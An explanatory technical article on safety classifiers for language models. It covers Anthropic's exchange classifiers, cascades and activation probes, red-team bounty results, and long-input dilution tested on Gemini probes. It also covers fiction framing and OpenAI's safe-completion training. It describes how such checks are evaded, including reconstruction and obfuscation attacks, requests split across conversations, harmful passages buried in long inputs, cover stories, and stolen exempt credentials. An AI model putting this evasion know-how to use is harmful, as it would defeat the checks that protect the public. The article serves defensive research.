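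4. If a score passes the threshold, the service stops the answer. Otherwise, the model continues and the classifier scores the next batch.

The classifier doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch, because the service stores the results of the first pass. Without that storage, checking long conversations this way would take a lot of computation.

Step 3 addresses both weaknesses. In a reconstruction attack, the model often begins by reassembling the scattered request, so the classifier may recognise the request in the answer even if it couldn't in the prompt. In output obfuscation, the prompt usually contains whatever a reader needs to interpret the disguise. The attacker now has to find a disguise that the guarded model can follow but the classifier can't, even though both have the same text.

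Anthropic applied a standard input classifier, fine-tuned from its small Claude Haiku 3.5 model, to whole exchanges. This required no special training method. A developer could keep an output classifier as an extra layer, but Anthropic tested the exchange classifier without one.

Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The rate per thousand queries fell by about half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089. Four of the jailbreaks against the older design got the model to answer all the target questions, and the red-teamers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one jailbreak did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

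Some of this improvement may have come from using a larger model. The older system checked answers with a model smaller than Haiku, whereas the exchange classifier used Haiku. Anthropic's earlier experiments had shown that larger classifiers are more robust, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from including the prompt and how much came from the larger model. The larger model also made the new system about 50% more expensive.

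### The two-stage cascade

To bring the cost down, Anthropic put a cheaper exchange classifier in front of the expensive one, an arrangement called a cascade. If the two classifiers cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first escalates a share q of the traffic to the second, the average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + q × c₂

In Anthropic's system, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the average compute per exchange is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, compared with 3 if the second classifier ran on everything. Although the first classifier uses less compute per run, it accounts for 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the total because it runs on every exchange.

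Further savings have to come mainly from the first stage. Halving the escalation rate would lower average compute from 1.3 to 1.15, while halving the first classifier's compute would lower the average to 0.8.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from updating the second-stage classifier and the software around it, which cut compute by a factor of three. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 implied by the rounded figures above.

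The service blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so the system can't catch more harmful exchanges than the first classifier does. In a hypothetical case where the first classifier flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those, the system blocks about 88%. An attacker has to fool only one classifier, so Anthropic set the first one's threshold low enough to send the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data to the second.

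Red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in the cascade over 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand, which is almost exactly the rate for the single exchange classifier. No jailbreak from the bounty programme got the model to answer all the target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

Anthropic notes that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports an automated attack that also produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic confirmed this result. The paper recommends monitoring patterns across traffic instead of relying on checks of single interactions.

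### Replacing the first stage with a probe

Because the first stage dominated the cost, Anthropic replaced it with an activation probe. At each token t, the guarded model has already computed a long list of activations, h_t. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

z_t = w · h_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

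Here w is the list of weights and z_t is a raw score called a logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, a logit of 3 to about 95%, and a logit of −4 to about 2%. Training the probe means finding good values for w and b.

Using a probe takes much less computation than running a separate classifier. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic estimates that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

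#### Averaging the scores

A service that stops an answer at the first high score is vulnerable to stray readings, since one odd token could block a harmless answer. Anthropic therefore trains the probe on the average of the last M logits:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

Anthropic found that averaging logits over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −2. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average logit is −1.375, which gives about 20%. Sustained evidence of harm would still raise the average. A much longer window would dilute that evidence too, and performance fell when Anthropic averaged over too many tokens.

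In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running average and gradually discounts older ones. The service then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

#### Leaving harmless beginnings alone

The probe has the same labelling problem as the 2025 output classifier. Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. Two exchanges might share the same harmless opening, with only one turning harmful later. If training gave every token equal weight, the opening would be labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The probe could then do no better than assign the opening a 50% probability of harm, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

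Anthropic's answer is a softmax-weighted loss, where the loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. It gives each position a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

weight_t = e^(z̄_t) / (sum of e^(z̄_j) over all positions j)

loss = sum over t of weight_t × error_t

The error is −ln(p_t) when the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p_t) when it is harmless, where p_t now comes from the averaged logit. A temperature setting controls how much more weight higher scores get, and the formula above uses Anthropic's value of 1.

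In an invented example, an exchange has four positions with averaged logits of −4, −4, −4 and 3. The probe has rated the first three positions harmless and the last one harmful.

| Label of the whole exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's scores are appropriate: low during the harmless opening and high at the end. With equal weights, the probe still receives a large penalty, nearly all of it from the three low-scoring positions. Softmax weighting gives those positions less than 0.3% of the total weight combined, so training barely changes their scores.

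If the exchange is harmless, the probe has raised a false alarm at the last position. Equal weights average that mistake with three correct predictions, but softmax weights put almost the entire penalty on it. Softmax weighting therefore suits a live service, where a single false alarm can cut off an answer.

The probe can't avoid the penalty by rating everything harmless. If it gave all four positions of a harmful exchange a logit of −4, their weights would be equal and the loss would be about 4.02. Training would then raise the scores until some part of the exchange scored clearly higher than the rest.

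### How well the probe performed

Anthropic trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract CBRN information. The training data included no exchanges from these people. Every classifier in the comparison used a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than the first-stage classifier it would replace and almost as well as the second-stage Haiku-based classifier. Averaging and softmax weighting each improved the results, and the two together worked best. Reading fewer of the model's layers made the probe worse.

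The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, a difference that doesn't show up in their equal refusal rates on WildChat. A developer using a probe should therefore account for specialist traffic when setting its threshold.

Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, probably because a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on the attacks were less closely correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data. Anthropic also thinks a probe is harder to fool, because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than its internal activations.

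This test can't show how the probe would hold up against people trying to beat it, because the attackers were targeting other systems. Anthropic also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't cover very long inputs. It chose the weights for each pair of classifiers using the same exchanges it scored them on, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. That bias is probably small for the winning pair, since equal weights worked nearly as well as the best ones.

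### The January 2026 system

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model answers. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The service then bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, or an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives it −3, or 5%. The combined logit is −0.25, or about 44%. Both stages therefore affect the final decision, whereas in an ordinary cascade the second would overrule the first. A high probe score can get an exchange blocked even when the classifier's score is somewhat low, and once an exchange has been escalated, a high classifier score can get it blocked even when the probe's score is somewhat low.

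Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment throughout December 2025, scoring live Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so about one escalated exchange in 110 would have led to a refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### Comparing the four systems

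Anthropic used bounties to test all four designs. It gave red-teamers access to a guarded model and asked them to find a single strategy that would get the model to answer eight CBRN questions. The maximum payment was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. For each question, a language model listed the key details in an unguarded model's answers, and separate language model calls scored the red-teamers' answers against that list. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five of the eight questions.

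Some systems received much more testing than others, so Anthropic divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries. It counted queries only from users the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who had joined for free access to the model.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Reported hours to find | Relative compute cost | Refusals in real traffic |
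| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 (average of four that answered every question) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100 (the one that answered every question) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 (average of high-risk vulnerabilities) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 (the only one) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

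The clearest result is that the final system used less than a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Red-teamers didn't find vulnerabilities in it any faster. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker, because one vulnerability is too few to distinguish it reliably from the two systems before it.

The hours don't form a consistent series either, because they are the finders' own estimates and refer to different kinds of jailbreak for different systems. They also cover only the time that successful attackers spent, not the total effort, which Anthropic estimates from its usage logs at 1,736 hours for the final system.

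Anthropic changed the test between the second and third systems. It raised the top reward, gave red-teamers sample questions with their scoring lists, and replaced four of the eight target questions. The first two changes should have helped attackers. The new questions could have made the test easier or harder, because questions vary widely in difficulty. In the 2025 prototype test, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

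Anthropic says that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that passed on all eight questions. But the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on a majority of questions. The one high-risk vulnerability passed on at least six of the eight, so it would be universal under that definition. Comparing claims about universal jailbreaks therefore requires knowing how many questions each attack had to get answered, and in how much detail.

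Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the first generation's, using the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. But it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% rate of Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the older design. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both had lower refusal rates than the final system.

The 0.05% figure also applies only to CBRN classifiers on one model's traffic. Harmless and harmful work look more alike in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 trigger by mistake less often than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

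The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but Anthropic designed the systems and also ran and graded the tests. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, which is a good reason to want independent tests of its successor.

### Exchanges that the classifiers never check

A robust classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. During the 2025 bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software bug. The output classifier had worked, but the service let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic now advises developers to test the whole service, because such bugs can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak.

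A larger gap became public in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers had been off for 133 million contractor chats, and that Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict as a result. Red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed this. Developers need a separate check that the classifiers are on for every route to the model, including internal and contractor access.

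Anthropic deliberately leaves some gaps by exempting vetted users whose legitimate work the classifiers would block. According to the February risk report, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting customers of a product for people with US security clearances. An attacker with stolen credentials from an exempt organisation could avoid the classifiers altogether, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys.

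Checks run after an answer can catch some of what live classifiers miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation after each response it gives. The rating includes the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Producing it takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

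On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the January system refused, so it would be far too high for automatic blocking but may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine further. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which could have missed some misuse. Since June, self-assessment has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is more persuasive evidence.

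Self-assessment may be vulnerable in a way that a separate classifier isn't, because the attacker has been trying to manipulate the same model that rates the conversation. The rating also comes too late to withhold the response.

### Harmful tasks split across conversations

An exchange classifier doesn't receive text from other conversations, so it can still miss a decomposition attack that sends each piece in a new conversation. Neither the probe nor the second stage changes this, because both work on the same exchange. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a stateful defence, describes defences without memory as blind to such attacks.

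Anthropic's red-team results offer little evidence about what someone could work out by combining permitted answers, because the graders scored how fully the guarded model answered eight harmful questions.

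## Checking long inputs

A classifier can stop a harmful request only if it reads the harmful passage and gives it enough weight. Long inputs make both harder. Google's Gemini models accept about a million tokens at once, so a harmful request of a few sentences can be a tiny fraction of what a classifier has to check.

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured how much this weakens protection. They placed short harmful samples in harmless Wikipedia text and ran 13 safety classifiers on the results. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the harmful samples in texts of about 250 words and 25% in texts of about 32,000 words. The share of harmless texts they passed barely changed, so a service that tracked only false alarms would have missed the drop in detection.

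Scores on short text were a poor guide to scores on long text. WildGuard-7B caught 86% of harmful samples at the shortest length and 0.1% at the longest, whereas GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell from 84% to 69%. On the longest texts, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs contained no usable verdict, and the researchers counted these as errors. A service needs a rule for such cases, because if it allows these requests by default, it will miss every harmful one among them.

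### Why length weakens a classifier

Many classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small model that detects attempts to manipulate other models, reads up to 512 tokens at a time. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a classifier designed for inputs up to 256 tokens. In a test of whether answers matched a source document, a 256-token limit cut off the question and the answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens. That test was about factual errors, but truncation would hide a harmful request in the same way.

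Commercial filters have length limits too, and buyers may struggle to find out what they are. One page of Google Cloud's documentation for its Model Armor filter gives a limit of 10,000 tokens for jailbreak detection, while another Google Cloud page gives 65,536. Anyone relying on such a filter should test what happens to text beyond the limit.

A classifier that reads the whole input can still miss the harmful part if it averages its scores. Suppose that, on an activation probe's logit scale, 16 harmful tokens in a 20,000-token input score +4 and the other 19,984 score −4:

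average = (16 × 4 + 19,984 × (−4)) / 20,000 ≈ −3.99

That average corresponds to a 1.8% probability of harm, the same to one decimal place as for a completely harmless text. The harmful part would have to fill half the input to bring the average up to 0, or a 50% probability. A moving window of 16 tokens still peaks at +4, or 98%, when it covers the harmful passage. The window has to be short, because a 160-token window would peak at only −3.2, or about 4%.

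Developers also train most classifiers on short examples, in which the harmful content makes up much of the text, so the classifiers get little practice at finding a small harmful passage in a long harmless text.

Developers are reluctant to fix this by having a capable model read everything, because a classifier as large as the guarded model could double the cost of the service. Probes avoid most of this expense.

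### Separating dilution from length

Adding harmless text to an input makes it longer and also reduces the share that is harmful. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues also tested long texts, each made entirely of copies of one harmful sample. Average recall on these fell from 85% for the shortest texts to 68% for the longest, a drop of 18 percentage points. The drop was 51 points when harmless text surrounded a single harmful sample. They conclude that dilution causes most of the loss in recall.

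The comparison may exaggerate dilution somewhat, because some of the apparent effect could be truncation. A classifier whose window cuts off the end of a text can still find a harmful sample when the whole text is made of copies, but it may miss a single sample altogether. Evidence from inside six of the classifiers still supports dilution as a major cause, since the weight their final decision gave to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew.

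*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests classifiers on prompts to which a service has added retrieved documents. It finds that one document changes many verdicts while further documents change few more, and concludes that length is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. These results are still consistent with dilution, because the first document reduces the request's share of the prompt the most. If a 50-word request comes with 200-word documents, its share falls from 100% to 20% with the first document, to 11% with the second and to 8% with the third. The study also counts changed verdicts, which aren't the same as missed harmful requests.

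### Checking in chunks

The most direct remedy is to split the input into chunks and check each one, because harmful text then makes up a larger share of at least one chunk than it did of the whole input. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the chunks in parallel. Researchers have known since 2024 that very long prompts can get past a model's safety training. Chen and colleagues tested chunking on benchmarks that included long-context attacks and found that it improved the average result of six classifiers by 22%.

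The price is more false positives, because every chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If each chunk has a false-positive rate f and the errors are independent, the share of harmless documents with at least one flagged chunk is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where n is the number of chunks. With f = 0.1% and 50 chunks, that is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

| Chunks per document | Harmless documents flagged at 0.1% per chunk | Rate per chunk needed to flag only 0.1% of documents |
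| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 500 | 39% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 1 in 2 million |

A million-token input contains nearly 2,000 chunks of 512 tokens. If the developer raised the threshold until the classifier flagged only one harmless chunk in 2 million, the classifier would also miss more harmful chunks, and the developer would need many millions of harmless chunks to measure that false-positive rate.

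In real documents, false alarms on different chunks aren't independent. A harmless virology paper might trigger the classifier in ten places, which still counts as one flagged document. With 50 chunks and a 0.1% false-alarm rate per chunk, the share of harmless documents flagged could range from 0.1%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 5%, if they never do. Clustering therefore lowers the number of documents flagged, but it concentrates the false alarms on people whose work resembles misuse.

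Chunks also need to overlap, or a boundary could cut a harmful passage in two. Splitting an input of N tokens into chunks of w tokens that overlap by v tokens produces (N − v) / (w − v) chunks, rounded up. A 20,000-token input split into 512-token chunks produces 40 chunks without overlap and 78 with an overlap of 256 tokens, so overlapping by half roughly doubles the number of chunks to check.

Overlapping the chunks doesn't help when the pieces of a request are far apart and no chunk is harmful alone, as in a reconstruction attack. An exchange classifier may still catch the request from the answer. Chunking a single input also doesn't help against harmless-looking messages spread over an account's history, which need a different kind of monitor.

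### Scoring the worst passage

A probe doesn't need to split the text, because it scores every token and can base its decision on the highest-scoring passage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind compared several ways of doing this on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The team trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short: 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless requests and 41 conversations that became malicious over several turns. It then tested the probes on long inputs that were not in the training data. The team made these by combining short requests with code from public repositories, using similar methods for the harmless and harmful inputs. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team also chose each probe's threshold without using long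 inputs.

| Classifier | How it combines the text | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Averages all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Takes a weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe with running average | Takes the highest value of the running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | Takes the highest single-token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
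| Rolling-window attention probe | Takes the highest 10-token weighted averages | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | Reads the whole input | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed almost everything, as expected when a few harmful tokens are averaged with many harmless ones. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but enough harmless text can still outweigh them. Suppose each of 16 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful tokens would have 94% of the total weight among 1,000 harmless tokens, but less than 2% among 900,000.

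Taking the highest score solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long inputs, because a harmless text with more tokens is more likely to get a high score by chance. The MultiMax probe, which adds up the highest scores from several learned scorers, missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless inputs. A version with 20 scorers flagged 82% of them. A threshold that works for short text can therefore be much too low for long text, so a service that uses a maximum should set its thresholds using harmless inputs of every length it accepts.

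As a compromise, the rolling-window probe averages within each window of 10 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes, and then takes the maximum across windows. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments, although other designs performed about equally well overall. Their results informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The threshold still matters a great deal. The team chose it by giving missed attacks a tenth of the weight of false alarms on ordinary traffic. In an earlier version of the analysis, missed attacks had only a fiftieth of the weight of false alarms. With that earlier weighting, the same type of probe flagged 0.4% of long harmless inputs instead of 1.2%, but missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%.

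The exact miss rates are also uncertain. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks for testing, but according to an appendix, only 436 remained after the team removed those that overlapped with the training data. The percentages in the table fit an even smaller test of 231 attacks. If so, the rolling-window probe missed seven attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14, too few to be confident that the probe is better. But the difference between 3% and 99% is far too large to be due to chance.

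These results raise the question of whether Anthropic's probes, which use a running average in live service, also flag many long harmless inputs. Google DeepMind modelled its running-average probe on earlier Anthropic work, and that probe flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs. It did little smoothing, because the latest three tokens carried 87.5% of the weight. Anthropic's newer probes read all the model's layers and are trained differently, so they may do much better. Anthropic's static test doesn't settle the question, because it cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, while Google DeepMind's long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000.

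### Training on long examples

Google DeepMind also trained an attention probe on long inputs. Its miss rate fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%, so this kind of probe can handle long text if it is trained on enough of it. But training cost 22 times as much. The activations for a large set of million-token inputs don't fit in the memory of the chips used to train the probe.

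The rolling-window probe achieved similar results after training only on short examples. Developers who retrain probes with every new model, or want to try many designs, therefore have a strong reason to change how the probe combines its scores before turning to long training data. They still need long examples for testing, but testing takes far fewer resources than training.

Neither remedy makes a probe robust to disguised requests. To build its long attacks, Google DeepMind placed harmful requests before, after or among code from public repositories, which tests whether a probe can find a small harmful passage. An attacker can also change the wording of that passage, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

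### Summarising before judging

Another option is to have a model summarise the input and then run the classifier on the summary. The classifier reads less text, but the summarising model still has to read the whole input, which limits how much compute the service saves. The summary may also leave out the harmful passage, since a faithful summary of a large codebase can omit a single odd sentence.

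In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, shortening a text helped or hurt detection depending on what was kept. Six classifiers caught 48% of harmful samples when they read the full text. They caught 70% when the researchers kept only the harmful sample, and 24% when the researchers instead kept an equal amount of randomly chosen surrounding text. A service doesn't know in advance which passage is harmful, so summarizing the input could raise or lower detection. Summaries are safer as extra context for a reviewer than as a replacement for the text.

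### Escalating long inputs

The best probes wrongly flag around 1% of harmless long inputs, which matters less if a flag only triggers a second check. Google DeepMind's cascade allows requests that its probe scores below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. It would be nearly useless on long inputs if the probe's averaging hid the harmful passage, because it would rarely send those inputs to Flash.

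The second classifier needs its own test on long text, because a more capable or expensive model isn't necessarily better at this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13% of the long attacks, about twice as many as Flash, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%.

Long inputs also make escalation take more compute than the share of escalated requests suggests. For example, suppose a service receives 990 requests of 1,000 tokens and ten of 900,000. The ten long requests are only 1% of all requests, but escalating them would send 90% of all tokens to the stronger classifier. Sending it only the highest-scoring passages and the text around them would take far less compute, but would again miss requests whose pieces are scattered across the input.

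## Requests framed as fiction or research

A classifier can detect the harmful passage in a request and still allow the request because of the story around that passage. Framing changes a request's apparent purpose without changing the information requested.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a question about igniting pyrotechnics that asked for exactly the same information. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 either to comply or to refuse, and the model's choice depended on what the wording implied about the person asking.

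### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

Most novelists, teachers and scientists who explain a sensitive request are probably telling the truth, but an attacker can give the same explanation just as easily.

Bayes' rule shows how much such a claim is worth:

odds of harm after the claim = odds before it × (share of attackers who make the claim / share of honest users who make it)

A user's claim to be doing research is reassuring only if attackers make it less often than honest users do. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask about a sensitive subject. Ten are attackers, and 30% of the 990 honest users mention research. If no attacker mentions research, everyone who does is harmless. But once the service becomes more lenient towards researchers, attackers have a reason to make the same claim. If all ten do, they make up 3.3% of the 307 people who mention research, compared with 1% of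 everyone who asked, so users who make the claim are slightly more likely than average to be attackers. If the service then treated the claim as suspicious, it would penalise the 297 honest users who make it, and the attackers could stop mentioning research.

### Judging the purpose or judging the answer

A service can avoid this problem by judging what an answer would enable a reader to do, whatever reason the sender gives. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Under its earlier rules on illicit behaviour, the model refused any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like one that did. Under the newer rules, as Yuan and colleagues describe them, the model considers whether its response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Procedures, troubleshooting and sensitive data all count towards that. The model may give a broad overview of how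 car thieves work, for instance, but not a detailed guide.

Suppose a user who says they are a novelist asks for a scene in which a chemist prepares a poison in a rented garage while a police officer questions the neighbours. A service that judges requests by their purpose has to decide whether the claim is true. If it accepts the claim, it has no clear reason to leave out a real procedure the user says the scene needs. If it rejects the claim, it refuses the whole scene, even though nearly all of it is harmless.

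A service that judges the answer by its content doesn't have to decide whether the person asking is really a novelist. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a chemist makes a poison while hearing voices outside. The tension comes from the voices and the chemist's shaking hands, so the model can leave out real substances, quantities and steps with little loss to the novel. A poisoner who pretends to be a novelist gets the same scene and learns nothing useful about making poison.

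| Request | Judging purpose, claim believed | Judging purpose, claim doubted | Judging the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tense scene with no working procedure | Writes it | Refuses | Writes it |
| The same scene with a working procedure | Writes it, including the procedure | Refuses | Writes the scene without the procedure |

Under OpenAI's newer rules, a user's stated intent still matters when it counts against them. If someone clearly says they want to cause harm, the model refuses to give even general information that it would give anyone else. This asymmetry makes sense because few people gain anything by falsely saying they want to hurt someone. The rule mainly catches careless attackers, since others can avoid it by not stating their intent.

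Judging an answer by its content is harder when the reader's skill is unknown, because an overview that is useless to a beginner could give an expert the one detail they were missing. Content rules also do little against split requests, because they allow each piece that looks harmless alone. They work much better for novelists than for toxicologists, who may be asking precisely for the dangerous detail that a novel can do without.

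An exchange classifier reads the prompt along with the answer, which helps it interpret disguised answers but also exposes it to the cover story. A classifier that reads only the answer is much less influenced by the story but more likely to miss a disguise. Developers who use an exchange classifier should therefore test whether changing the story in the prompt changes how it classifies the same answer.

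### Separating framing from content in training

Written rules are easier to apply consistently when they come with matched examples, which are nearly alike but have opposite labels. The garage scene with and without a working procedure is one such pair. Both versions have the same fictional framing, so a classifier trained on them can learn that fiction may be harmful or harmless depending on its content. The training data also needs examples of the same content in different framings, all with the same label, so that the classifier learns that framing alone shouldn't change the verdict.

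An unbalanced training set can teach a classifier to treat fictional framing as a sign that a request is harmless. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 fictional requests, 90% of them harmless, and 1,000 direct questions, half of them harmless. A classifier that passes all fiction would classify 900 of the 1,000 fictional requests correctly without using their content, so training would partly reward it for relying on the framing. To prevent this, the developer can write every harmful and harmless request in every framing. The harmful share is then the same in each framing, so framing alone doesn't help predict whether a request is harmful. Developers who already generate training samples from written rules, as Anthropic does, can produce these variations with fairly little extra work.

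The same sets of examples are also useful for testing. An attacker can choose the framing, so a tester should count a harmful request as blocked only if the classifier blocks it in every framing. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in each of five framings. If it misses the same requests every time, an attacker who tries all five framings gets 5% of requests through. If it misses different requests each time, the attacker gets 25% through. Average recall is 95% in both cases, so it doesn't show the difference. An average is more informative for false positives, provided the tester weights each framing by how often honest users choose it.

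### Safe completions

OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5, which teaches the model itself to limit the harm its answers could enable. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of this training.

In the first stage, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then records its reasoning and answer as a training example. Another model filters out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. The examples include full answers to harmless requests, general guidance on restricted subjects, and refusals that give a brief reason and suggest safer alternatives.

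In the second stage, the model tries out answers and receives a reward for each. One grading model scores the answer's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A refusal can earn some credit for helpfulness if it offers useful alternatives. These invented scores show how the reward might work for a dual-use request:

| Response | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
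| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full working detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Most of the detail, with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

General guidance receives the highest reward, so training pushes the model towards it. Refusal training has no such middle option. It rewards the model for refusing correctly, so the model must first decide whether the request is harmful.

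However, multiplying the scores doesn't make safety an absolute limit. If the safety grader gave the minor violation 0.8 instead of 0.5, its reward would be 0.72, higher than the 0.6 for general guidance. With these helpfulness scores, the violation earns the higher reward whenever its safety score is above about 0.67 (0.6/0.9). The method therefore depends heavily on how low the safety grader scores small violations. Both graders also read the prompt, so a misleading frame could still influence the reward.

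#### Measured results

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The production models also differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the effect of the training method.

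On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, safe completions made the controlled model safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones.

Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They used their own judgement of safety, without OpenAI's policy.

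| Pair | Safety training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Production | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Production | Safe completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

Safe completions clearly made the models more helpful in these comparisons, while the difference in safety was smaller. The reviewers still judged about one in ten safe-completion answers unsafe, although some reviewers may have been stricter than OpenAI's policy.

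The largest gain in OpenAI's automated helpfulness scores was on malicious prompts, where the controlled model improved by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding safety information to refusals could account for most of that gain, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety information scores 2.

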